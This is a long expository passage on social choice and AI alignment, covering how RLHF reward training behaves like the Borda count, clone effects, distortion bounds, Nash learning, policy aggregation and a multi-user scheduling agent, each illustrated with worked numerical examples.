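The alternative is to weaken the Pareto condition so that it no longer covers spurious agreements. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler apply it only when everyone assigns the same probabilities to the options' outcomes. They prove that a group satisfies this restricted condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs. The weights for beliefs can differ from the weights for values, so a group could rely on its best forecasters without giving their wishes any extra weight. The restricted condition doesn't cover the cake bet, so the robot may halve the cake.

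This restriction also excludes some agreements that don't depend on a disagreement. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a weaker test. Everyone involved must prefer the deal given their own beliefs, and there must be at least one belief that would lead them all to prefer it if they shared it. Suppose the founder of a start-up thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own million dollars. An investor who thinks the chance is only 30 per cent puts up the money for half the profit. This deal passes because both would still want it if they agreed on either figure. A bet on whether oil will cost more than 100 dollars a barrel fails, and so does the cake bet. The test requires knowing people's utilities but not their actual beliefs, which may be harder to find out.

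The case for honouring the cake bet is that Alice and Bob own the robot and both want the bet. Refusing it could also stop two parties from cooperating at all. If each expected to get 22 without a joint machine, both would accept the bet, from which each expects 27, and reject the even split, which gives each 20. Two AI systems or two nations that are free to walk away could easily be in this position, and neither has asked the machine to judge whether the parties' beliefs are reasonable.

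A company that sets a policy for millions of users is more like Mongin's observer. Its users haven't negotiated with each other, and if two groups support a policy only because each expects to win, one of them will be disappointed. The company therefore needs a better justification than both groups' support. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler similarly argue that society can't justify the duel by the men's agreement, though they don't argue that it shouldn't take place.

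### Outside options, private information and honest reports

Critch lists several problems his rule doesn't solve. It doesn't choose the starting weights, and it allows a weight of 1 for Alice and 0 for Bob, which Bob would refuse if he had any better alternative. Even with acceptable weights, several policies may tie for the highest total, and some of them may leave one party worse off than it would be without a deal. Critch suggests changing the utility functions very slightly so that the Pareto frontier is curved and the ties disappear. One of the NeurIPS referees raised the more basic concern that people often prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else.

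The rule also assumes that the parties have already taken each other's beliefs into account and still disagree. If Bob has seen test pictures from the camera and Alice hasn't, she should treat his confidence in green as evidence. She might offer him some of her weight in exchange for the pictures, but Critch doesn't have a procedure for such trades.

When people have private information, an opinion they all share can mislead an outside observer. In an example from Mongin, two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains very few white ones, see only their own ball, and put it back. Both report that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Only someone who had drawn a white ball would think so, since the other person probably drew a black one. An observer who hears both reports can therefore conclude that both balls were white and the total is even.

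The restricted Pareto condition has the same weakness. According to *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024), the condition can require a group to follow a preference that every member would drop if they pooled what they knew. A planner who knew enough about the members' beliefs to apply the condition would also know enough to pool the information for them.

The last problem is that the rule can reward a party for lying about its beliefs. Another referee thought it would discourage this, because a party that reports beliefs it doesn't hold will predict the observations less well and lose weight. But suppose that in the cake example the starting weights are equal and Alice says that red and green are equally likely. If the cake looks red, she has 83 per cent of the weight and still gets the whole cake. If it looks green, she has 36 per cent instead of 10, which is just enough for the robot to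 halve the cake rather than give it all to Bob. The lie raises the arrangement's expected value to Alice from 27 to 29, judged by her true beliefs. It lowers the expected value to Bob, judged by his, from 27 to 18, which is less than he would get from an even split.

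## How preference training merges the judgements of many people

Critch's rule keeps each party's utilities and beliefs separate until the machine has to act. Companies that train chatbots can't usually do this, because they don't have a utility function for any of their users. Instead, they ask many people to compare answers, pool the comparisons, and train a single model to predict them. Under ideal conditions this works like the Borda count, a voting rule, even though the developers didn't set out to use one.

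### From pairs of answers to one score

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many annotators each read prompts with two possible answers and pick the better answer. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical reward.

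Training needs a formula that connects rewards to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers one answer to another is

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ),

where g is the first answer's reward minus the second's. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. A gap of 1 makes it 73 per cent and a gap of 2 makes it 88 per cent.

Each comparison in the data adds log(1 + e⁻ᵍ) to a total called the loss, where g is now the reward of the answer the annotator chose minus the reward of the one they rejected. If the chosen answer's reward is higher by 1, the comparison adds 0.31, and if it is lower by 1, it adds 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the loss.

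The developers then train the chatbot to give answers with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, this multiplies the probability of each answer by eᵝʳ, where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly the developers optimise, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the one with the higher reward becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times when β is 10. A small mistake in the rewards can therefore have a large effect on what the chatbot says.

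The Bradley-Terry formula uses the same reward function for every annotator. As Halpern and colleagues point out, this treats conflicting choices as noisy readings of a shared standard. If two thirds of the choices favour one answer, the model gives that answer a somewhat higher reward, whether the annotators were each unsure or were split into two opposed camps.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that if each person has their own Bradley-Terry rewards, no method that sees only pooled comparisons can always recover the average rewards, however much data it has. Suppose everyone in one population picks answer a over answer b one time in three, while in another, half the people pick a 1 per cent of the time and the other half pick it 66 per cent of the time. Answer a wins a third of the comparisons in both populations, but b's average reward exceeds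 a's by 0.69 in the first and 1.97 in the second.

### Why the rewards follow the Borda score

An answer's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against a randomly drawn alternative. If data is unlimited and training can set each answer's reward freely, the learned rewards rank the answers by their Borda scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for preference training, but the central equation goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

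The proof is short. If we raise one answer's reward slightly, the loss changes in proportion to the difference between two numbers: the answer's average win rate as the model predicts it, and its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score. When the loss is as small as possible, a slight change in a reward can't reduce it, so the two numbers must be equal for every answer. An answer with reward t has a predicted win rate of

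the average, over all answers z, of 1 / (1 + e⁻⁽ᵗ⁻ʳ⁾),

where r is the reward of z, and a comparison of an answer with itself counts as a tie. This average rises with t, so the answer with the higher reward must also have the higher Borda score.

Suppose a user asks what is wrong with their first novel, and the chatbot can give a blunt answer (A), a tactful one (B) or a vague one (C). Suppose also that 51 per cent of the annotators rank these A, B, C and 49 per cent rank them B, C, A. An answer's Borda score is its average win rate against the other two. A wins 51 per cent of its comparisons with each, so it scores 0.51. B wins 49 per cent against A and all of them against C, so it scores 0.745. C wins 49 per cent against A and none against B, so it scores 0.245. B therefore gets the highest reward, although A is the Condorcet winner.

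If we set A's reward to 0, the loss is smallest when B's is 0.71 and C's is −0.80. The fitted model then makes these predictions:

| Comparison | Annotators who agree | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 51% | 33% |
| A over C | 51% | 69% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Every prediction is wrong by 18 percentage points, but the errors cancel out in each answer's average. For example, A does worse than predicted against B and better than predicted against C. If the chatbot gave the three answers equally often before optimisation, it gives B 58 per cent of the time afterwards with β at 1, and 97 per cent of the time with β at 5.

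B is a reasonable choice, since nobody ranks it last and 49 per cent of annotators rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring widely acceptable answers over those with narrower but stronger support. Critics usually complain that it favours bland answers.

B wins only because C is in the data. C is nobody's first choice, and without it A would beat B by 51 to 49. This is the same failure of independence that the Borda count had with human voters, and it gives annotators the same reason to lie about their preferences. If everyone who prefers A claimed to like C better than B, B's score would fall to 0.49 and A would win with 0.51.

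### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

According to Halpern and colleagues, when several annotators have judged the same pair, the developers of many prominent systems train only on the majority's choice and discard the size of the majority as noise.

In the example, this turns 51 per cent into 100 per cent. A now wins all its comparisons, B wins half and C wins none, so A gets the highest reward. The procedure has become the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. (Because every comparison is now unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the gaps between the rewards grow, so training also needs a penalty on large rewards. The Borda result holds with this penalty too.)

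Keeping only the majority's choice for each pair, which looks like a way to clean the data, changes the winner here only if there are enough annotators per pair. If developers ask three random people about each pair, A beats B in only 51.5 per cent of the majority labels, and B still comes first. A needs more than two thirds of the labels to overtake B, which would require about 460 annotators per pair. With few annotators per pair and a close split, majority labels therefore leave the rule much closer to Borda than to Copeland.

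### Near-duplicate answers

The alternatives in a chatbot's training data are usually answers written by a language model, and many may be paraphrases of each other. Procaccia and colleagues show that adding a near-duplicate, or clone, can change which answer gets the highest reward.

In their example, 40 per cent of people tend to rank three answers X, Y, Z, another 30 per cent tend to rank them Z, X, Y, and the remaining 30 per cent tend to rank them Y, Z, X. Everyone's choices are somewhat random. Adding an exact copy of Z changes the Borda scores as follows:

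| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers | **0.54** | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| With a second copy of Z | 0.51 | **0.55** | 0.47 |

Adding a second copy of Z helps Y, which usually beats Z, and hurts X, which usually loses to Z, even though nobody's opinion has changed. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but this doesn't help with answers that differ only by a synonym or the order of two sentences.

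Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting the loss instead. They represent each answer as a point in a space where similar answers are close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. For example, if the space is a square with answers at three of its corners, their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a clone very close to one of the answers with a weight of 0.375, their combined weight is 0.42, and the other two answers keep nearly all of theirs. With this weighting, a close enough clone has almost no effect on the rewards.

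Another test of the method used the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the answers and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With ordinary training, answers about romance got the highest average reward, but adding near-duplicates put art first. With the weighted loss, adding near-duplicates barely changed the averages.

The test shows that the problem can occur, but Procaccia and colleagues don't measure how common it is in real training data. The repair also depends on how the developers measure similarity. Two answers that differ only in the word "not" may be rated as similar even though they have opposite meanings.

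### Reversing a unanimous preference

If everyone prefers one answer to another, the Borda count always ranks the preferred answer higher. Real reward models don't always, because they can't set each answer's reward separately. They have to score answers they have never seen, so they calculate every reward from the same parameters, and changing a parameter to fix one comparison changes many others.

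In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest such model, a linear one, which scores an answer by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding the results. They proved that training such a model with the Bradley-Terry loss, or any of a wide class of similar losses, can reverse a preference that every annotator shares. Their example uses six answers and two groups of annotators who disagree about most of them.

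Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the problem using an example with one annotator and three answers. Suppose the features are detail and warmth, and the annotator scores an answer by adding half its detail to its warmth. Suppose also that the squares of the model's weights must add up to 1. The loss is then smallest with a weight of about 0.998 on detail and 0.055 on warmth.

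| | Detail | Warmth | Annotator's score | Model's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Second answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Third answer | −0.1 | 0.1 | **0.05** | −0.09 |

The annotator prefers the third answer to the second, but the model ranks the second higher. Two of the three comparisons involve the first answer, which differs from the others mainly in detail, so weighting detail more heavily greatly reduces the loss. The second and third answers are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss.

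Disagreement between annotators has much the same effect as a limit on the weights. When they disagree about a comparison, widening the gap between the two rewards reduces the loss on one side's labels, but eventually increases the loss on the other side's labels by more. This keeps the weights small, and the comparisons that are most common or involve the largest differences influence them most.

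A more flexible model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. They prove the same for a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units, given suitable limits on its parameters. They expect the result to extend to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, but haven't proved it. Their proofs fix the form of the model first and then construct answers on which it fails, so they don't show how often a large reward model makes this mistake on ordinary data.

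Majority labels do not help either. Ge and colleagues prove that if the final ranking has to come from a linear reward, every rule based only on which answer the majority prefers in each pair can rank an answer below one that every annotator considers worse. Their own rule fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the answers that some linear reward could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the highest Copeland score. The rule works if each annotator's own ranking fits a linear reward.

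Another approach is to change the data. Hollender and Kraiczy show that linear rewards respect unanimity if the differences between the compared answers point equally often in every direction and all have the same length, provided that at least two annotators weigh the features differently. Developers can easily rescale the lengths, but they might have to collect many more comparisons to cover all directions evenly.

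Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, look for the smallest corrections to each answer's linear reward that would satisfy unanimity and agree with the majority wherever possible. These corrections exist only for answers in the data, so a working system has to use the linear part alone. On a real dataset that recorded each annotator's choices, the linear part of their model violated about 16 per cent fewer unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The violations therefore occur in real data as well as in constructed examples, and this method leaves most of them in place.

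Large groups of annotators rarely agree completely, which limits the practical importance of unanimity. But agreement may be common when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which trains a model on judgements about which answer better follows such principles. If one answer is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another, a reward model that ranks it lower is clearly wrong.

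### Disagreement in real data

How much damage this does depends on how much annotators disagree and why. Halpern and colleagues cite studies from 2022 to 2025 to support the view that people's ideas of a correct answer often differ with their background and culture. A small group of evaluators makes the comparisons, and the reward model then applies their judgements to everyone who uses the chatbot.

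Optimisation can widen the gap between the chatbot's answers and its users' preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe research on preference collapse, in which a chatbot mostly gives a few high-reward answers and majority views become even more dominant. The tactful answer's rise from 58 to 97 per cent is a small example. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, expect Borda-like training to disappoint majorities and erase minority views, but they don't measure either effect in deployed models.

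Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example of how a minority could lose out. A company trains a chatbot to help high school students apply to college, and asks its users which answers they prefer. Most users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Suppose 80 per cent of students lose one unit of utility from reading about the grants and 20 per cent gain 20 units, measured on a common scale. Mentioning the grants raises average utility by 3.2 units, but 80 per cent of students prefer answers that leave the grants out.

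They also measured a conflict between two standards in an Anthropic dataset, where annotators had chosen the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on this data and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher 52 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for one trained only on the harmlessness data. A model trained on both, without labels showing which standard applied to each comparison, did so 25 per cent of the time.

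One remedy is to have the model estimate a range of rewards for each answer. When the researchers used the bottom of each range as the answer's score, the harmful answer scored higher only 13 per cent of the time with one version of the model. That version's accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the ordinary model.

The main defence of ordinary training is that it works well when people mostly agree, and Halpern and colleagues accept that it has succeeded on tasks where they do. In the novel example, the Borda and Copeland rules both rank A first once more than two thirds of annotators prefer it.

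Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned rewards rank answers by their average utility if people's departures from the average are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same, reasonably ordinary distribution for each. Random slips and minor differences in taste fit these conditions fairly well, but the Pell Grant case doesn't, because opinions vary far more about one answer than about the other. When the learned ranking differs from the ranking by average utility, average utility isn't always the better guide, because it can give a small group with extreme preferences a great deal of influence.

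But agreement among annotators doesn't stop near-duplicates from changing which answer wins. Suppose 90 per cent of annotators now rank the answers A, B, C and 10 per cent rank them B, C, A. A has a Borda score of 0.90 and B has 0.55. If the data contains nine nearly identical versions of the vague answer C, B's score rises to 0.91 and it overtakes A, unless the developers merge the versions or give them less weight.

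## Voting rules that could replace the implicit one

Developers could feed the same comparisons into a rule other than the Borda count. But since pooled comparisons can't always reveal people's average utilities, any such rule may choose badly.

### What comparisons leave out

Suppose each user's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1. The chance that a user picks one answer over another follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with the gap in utility multiplied by a number η. The higher η is, the more reliably users pick the answer with higher utility. When η is 10, they pick it 73 per cent of the time if the gap is 0.1, and almost always if the gap is 1.

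Suppose about 32 per cent of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from B, while the rest get 0.1 from B and 0 from A. The first group nearly always picks A and the second picks it 27 per cent of the time, so A wins half of all comparisons. Its average utility is 0.32, compared with 0.07 for B. The comparisons would also split evenly if the two answers' names were swapped, which would make B the better one, or if nobody cared which answer they got.

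The first group cares ten times as much as the second, but its preference affects its choices only about twice as much. Its preference for A raises its chance of picking A from 50 per cent to nearly 100, while the second group's preference for B raises its chance of picking B from 50 to 73. Halpern and colleagues explain that pooled comparisons would reveal average utilities only if the chance of picking an answer rose linearly with the gap in utility between the answers.

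### How much average utility a rule can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses a ratio called distortion to measure how far a method can fall short of the best policy. Distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. With a distortion of 5, users can get as little as a fifth of the average utility that the best policy would give them.

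Their proof that some distortion is unavoidable extends the example above to many answers. A minority likes only one of them, and everyone else slightly likes all the others. Users split evenly on every pair, so no rule can find the minority's answer except by luck. The chosen answer will almost always have an average utility of 0.07 when 0.32 was available, a ratio of 4.6. The ratio approaches 5 as the majority's preference weakens and the minority shrinks correspondingly. In general, when each user makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below about η/2 for large η.

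Borda-type training does worse, with distortion at least on the order of η and at most on the order of η squared. When η is 10, the upper bound is 25.

These bounds are finite only because people's choices are noisy. If everyone always picked the answer they liked better, comparisons would contain no information about how strongly they preferred it, and the Borda count's distortion would be unbounded.

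If users each make several comparisons, a rule could look for patterns in one person's choices. The η/2 bound still holds for any rule that never gives more than an equal share of the probability to an answer that loses every head-to-head vote. Most well-regarded voting rules meet this condition. In a slightly altered version of the example, the answer with the highest average utility loses every head-to-head vote, so a rule could favour it only by overriding the majority in each one.

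Ordinary training can do far worse when it also has to keep the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour. Suppose η is 10 and nearly all users get 1 from answer C, 0.1 from A and nothing from B, while two users in 10,000 get 1 from B and nothing from the others. A's average utility is about 500 times B's. But A wins only 2.2 in 10,000 comparisons against C, while B wins 2.5 because a few users prefer it. If almost all the training comparisons involve C, B gets a higher reward than A. A chatbot that almost never gave answer C before, and can't change enough to start giving it, will then choose B.

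Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion in such cases can grow exponentially with η. Their proof requires training comparisons that differ greatly from what the chatbot tends to say, and they leave open how badly ordinary training can perform when the two match. The bounds are also for the worst-case population, which may be unlike any real one. Haghtalab has since co-written a follow-up, cited by Halpern and colleagues, whose title describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

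### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A maximal lottery is a random choice among options that no other option or lottery beats by majority on average. Suppose 40 per cent of users rank three answers A, B, C, another 35 per cent rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25 per cent rank them C, A, B. The majorities form a cycle:

| Comparison | Users who agree | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 65% | 30 points |
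| B over C | 75% | 50 points |
| C over A | 60% | 20 points |

With a three-way cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 0.5, B gets 0.2 and C gets 0.3. On average, this lottery ties with a rival that always answers A. It picks B with probability 0.2 and loses by 30 points, which lowers its average margin by 6 points. It picks C with probability 0.3 and wins by 20, which raises the average by 6. The lottery also ties with a rival that always answers B or always answers C.

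B has the highest Borda score, 0.55 to A's 0.525, but the smallest share of the lottery. Its score comes from its large win over C, and it loses clearly to A.

An assistant that followed the lottery would give answer A in half its conversations, B in a fifth and C in the rest. Two people who asked the same question could get different answers, as could one person who asked it twice. This might be welcome in suggestions for a story, but it would be alarming in advice about a medicine. A user could also keep asking until the assistant gave the answer they wanted.

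The lottery gives users their last choice more often than always answering B would (34.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent). Its advantage is that no majority has a lasting reason to complain, whereas some majority would prefer another answer to any fixed one.

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to training. Developers train a model to predict which of two answers a random annotator would prefer, instead of scoring each answer. Unlike scores, these predictions can represent a cycle. The chatbot then plays a game, usually against versions of itself. Both players answer the same prompt, and each player's payoff is the predicted chance that an annotator prefers its answer. Training aims for the chatbot with the best worst-case result against any opponent, with a penalty on both players for drifting from the earlier model. For one prompt with a limited set of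 answers and no penalty, this gives the maximal lottery.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the best possible distortion, about η/2, even when training limits how much the chatbot can change. When η is 10, an answer can tie with another that has nearly five times its average utility, as A and B did above, but the ratio can't exceed five. A maximal lottery at least ties with every alternative, including the best one, so it achieves at least a fifth of the best average utility. The Borda winner only has to do well against a typical answer in the data. The typical answer can be about five times better than the winner, and the best answer can be about five times better than the typical one. Multiplying these two factors gives the square.

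Rémi Munos and colleagues, who proposed Nash learning, tested it by fine-tuning a language model to summarise text. The test showed that the method can run on a real model but didn't measure whether users with opposed preferences were better off on average.

Maximal lotteries also handle duplicates better than the Borda count, though not perfectly. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't change the result. But suppose two answers are tied and a paraphrase of one is added. If the paraphrase wins 50.1 per cent of its comparisons with each of them, it receives all the probability.

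### Rules that protect minorities

A maximal lottery can still ignore a large minority. In the earlier example of feedback on a novel, it would always pick the blunt answer, which is the Condorcet winner, even though 49 per cent of annotators ranked it last.

Some rules give more weight to people who would do badly. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, so a rule that adds utilities treats them as equal. Multiplying the utilities of one user from each half gives 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second. This product is called Nash welfare, and maximizing it is Nash's bargaining rule with the disagreement point set at 0.

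The choice of zero therefore matters, as it did in bargaining. Another approach is to subtract a multiple of the standard deviation (0 for the first answer and 1 for the second) from the average.

One comparison per person can't support either rule, because it doesn't reveal how widely utilities are spread. Suppose that in one population, half the users love detail, half dislike it equally strongly, and nobody cares about warmth. In a second population, users are split the same way over warmth, and nobody cares about detail. Every comparison splits both populations evenly, even though a very detailed answer would please half of the first population, annoy the other half, and make no difference to the second.

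Two comparisons per person can tell these populations apart. Developers first ask each person to choose between a plain answer and one that is more detailed and warmer, then between a plain answer and one that is more detailed but colder. Everyone in the first population picks the plain answer either both times or neither time, while everyone in the second picks it exactly once.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that this works in general under three conditions. Each user's utility must be a weighted sum of an answer's features, everyone's vector of weights must have the same length, and developers must be able to find pairs of answers that differ in any chosen combination of features. One comparison per person is then enough to find the answer with the highest average utility, and two are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences.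 A single graded comparison, in which people can say they strongly prefer an answer, also works.

This seems to contradict Gölz and colleagues' result that no rule can reliably find the best average from one comparison per person. The difference comes mainly from the condition on length, which rules out cases where a minority cares intensely and the majority barely cares. Like the 0-1 scale, this condition assumes a particular way of comparing people.

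The practical obstacle is smaller. Ge and colleagues note that developers typically don't record who made each comparison, so they can't match up one person's choices. Anonymous identifiers would be enough to let them do this.

### Choosing a policy for many situations

A machine that acts over time needs a policy, which specifies what to do in every situation. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) adapts voting rules to the choice of a policy. Each person scores a policy by the share of all possible policies that they like less. To measure this share, the paper represents each policy as a point that records how often the machine would take each action in each situation. The points fill a solid shape, and the share is the fraction of its volume taken up by the policies the person likes less.

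The scores don't depend on anyone's choice of units, but listing the same action twice would change the shape and could therefore change them.

Under the Borda version, the policy with the highest total score wins. The max-quantile rule instead picks the policy whose lowest score from any user is highest. Suppose an assistant has three tasks and each of three users dislikes a different one. If it does each task a third of the time, every user prefers this to 4/9 of all possible policies, and no policy gives all three a higher score. However many users there are and whatever they want, the policy at the centre of mass of the set of possible policies gives everyone a score of at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, because any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side.

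A third rule gives groups a veto in proportion to their size. For example, a fifth of the users can block a policy if they all prefer the same alternatives to it and those alternatives make up more than four fifths of all policies.

Alamdari and colleagues tested several rules in a simulation with five warehouses, where an inspector could visit only one at a time. Each user cared about certain warehouses, and the researchers multiplied each user's losses from incidents by a random factor. They then rescaled the users' results to run from 0 to 1 and calculated two measures: the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well, and Nash welfare, here the geometric mean of the results.

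| Rule | Gini, 5 users | Nash welfare, 5 users | Gini, 10 users | Nash welfare, 10 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Help the worst off | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda | 0.02 | **0.54** | 0.10 | **0.68** |
| Max-quantile | **0.02** | **0.54** | **0.06** | 0.65 |

The Borda count did well here, although it isn't designed to be fair. The comparison disadvantaged the first two rules, because they used the randomly scaled utilities but the researchers judged them on the 0-1 scale. Relative utilitarianism, which rescales utilities before adding them, would have been a stronger competitor.

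Some rules are also hard to compute. Finding the policy that the most people consider ideal is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case, and even finding a good approximation is hard. The simulation had only 243 possible states, far fewer than a chatbot's possible conversations.

### Measuring a model by its impact

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) describe a model by its effects on people rather than its parameters. They assume that every decision is a choice between two options and that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the options' features. For each decision, they subtract one half from the model's probability of picking the first option, then multiply the result by the difference between the options' features. The average of these products over all decisions is the model's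 impact, a list with one number per feature.

For example, suppose the first answer always has 2 more units of detail and the model picks it 80 per cent of the time. A model that chooses at random would pick it 50 per cent of the time, so the impact on detail is 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6. Compared with random choice, someone who values each unit of detail at 5 gains 3, and someone who values it at −1 loses 0.6.

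The possible impacts form a convex shape with flat faces, and each person's welfare is a weighted sum of an impact's components. A designer can therefore maximise total welfare subject to a limit on harm, such as a rule that nobody may do worse than under random choice. The solution again maximises a weighted sum of utilities, with extra weight for people who would otherwise fall below the limit. The limit therefore helps set the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open.

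Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary preference training has the same average impact as picking a random annotator for each decision and following that person's choice. The result holds only if the decisions in training match those in use. If annotators always choose the option they prefer, nobody can gain by lying. Lying was rewarded in the Borda examples, where the answers competed with each other and the developers pushed the chatbot towards the winner. Here each decision has only two options, and the model reproduces the annotators' average choices without further optimisation.

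Following a randomly chosen person's preference can reduce total welfare when a minority cares strongly and a majority cares weakly, and the worst-case loss has no limit. In four sets of human choices, the estimated loss as a share of the highest possible total welfare was 15.7 per cent for kidney allocation, 26.0 per cent for language models' answers, 31.0 per cent for food distribution and 41.8 per cent for trolley problems, which ask whom a vehicle should hit. The loss was smaller where majorities were larger.

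The data on language models' answers came from 2,387 annotators. Some of them would have been worse off than under random choice, whether the model maximised total welfare, used ordinary training or followed people chosen at random. Limits on harm prevented this, but stricter limits lowered average welfare more. Most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people.

These estimates depend on how well the fitted utilities describe people. For trolley problems, the utilities predicted only 60 per cent of the choices held back for testing, compared with 74 to 88 per cent in the other three datasets. The food data came from 19 people. The Bradley-Terry formula also estimates the size of someone's utilities from how consistently they choose, so a careful annotator can seem to care more than a hasty one. One dataset contains judgements of language models' answers, but the researchers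 calculated the effects of each rule without training a language model to follow it.

### Separate models for different people

Aggregation is unnecessary when each person can get a different answer. A chatbot that knew each user's preference could give blunt feedback on a novel to the 51 per cent who want it and tactful feedback to the 49 per cent who prefer that.

Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to use more than one reward model. Developers can sort annotators into groups, by demographics or by their choices, and train a reward model for each group. They can also skip the sorting and train a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the population's. The chatbot could then show several answers, or use the model that best fits what a user says they want. Individual users rarely provide enough data for a model of their own, so developers can treat each person's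 reward as a mixture of a few shared ones and estimate the mixture from a handful of choices.

Members of a group still disagree, and a single reward still has to combine their judgements. Someone also has to decide how to draw the groups. Personalisation may reinforce what users already believe and narrow the information they see, so some researchers want to limit it. People also disagree about these limits, which apply to everyone.

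The larger difficulty is that many decisions affect more than one person. A kidney can go to only one patient, and an answer that helps one user commit fraud harms somebody else. Separate models could measure exactly how much Ana wants the fence mended and how much Ben wants the attic cleared, but the household robot's battery would still last for only one job.

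## One assistant taking instructions from several users

Preference training merges people's judgements before anyone uses the model. Other conflicts arise later, between people who share one assistant and know each other. Suppose Ruth asks her team's scheduling agent to arrange a budget meeting with her two employees, Omar and Ines. She would prefer Tuesday morning, but the meeting must include everyone and take place before the board meets on Wednesday evening. Omar asks for Thursday, because he wants to spend Wednesday on a client's report. Ines tells the agent privately that she has a hospital appointment on Tuesday morning and asks it not to tell the others.

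The agent has to know who is speaking, or Omar could move the meeting by signing a message "Ruth". It has to know what each person wants and how firmly. Tuesday is only Ruth's preference, but the board won't wait. It also has to know who has authority over what, since Ruth may choose the time of the meeting but has no say over Ines's treatment. Finally, it has to know what it may tell each person. It can tell Ruth that Ines is busy on Tuesday, but not that Ines will be in hospital.

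### Why a vote or a weighted sum is not enough

Suppose the three rate the possible days as follows:

| | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Omar | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Ines | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Total | 1.4 | 1.3 | **2.0** |
| Total, counting Ruth three times | **3.4** | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Thursday has the highest total and beats each of the other days by two votes to one, but the board will have met by then. If Ruth's preferences get more than 1.6 times the weight of each employee's, Tuesday wins instead, but Ines can't come that day. Wednesday is the only day that works, but it doesn't win at any weighting of Ruth's preferences.

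Wednesday would win easily if Ruth rated Thursday at −100 and Ines rated Tuesday at −100, but Omar could rate Wednesday at −100 too. To discount his rating and keep theirs, the agent needs facts that aren't in anyone's preferences: Ruth is entitled to set the deadline, Ines can't be in two places at once, and Omar isn't entitled to refuse a meeting because he would rather write a report.

The result can also reveal private information. Suppose Ruth knows Omar's ratings and knows that the agent adds all users' ratings with equal weight. Without Ines's ratings, Tuesday leads Thursday by 1.4 to 1. If the agent announces Thursday, Ruth can work out that Ines prefers Thursday to Tuesday by at least 0.4, and may wonder why.

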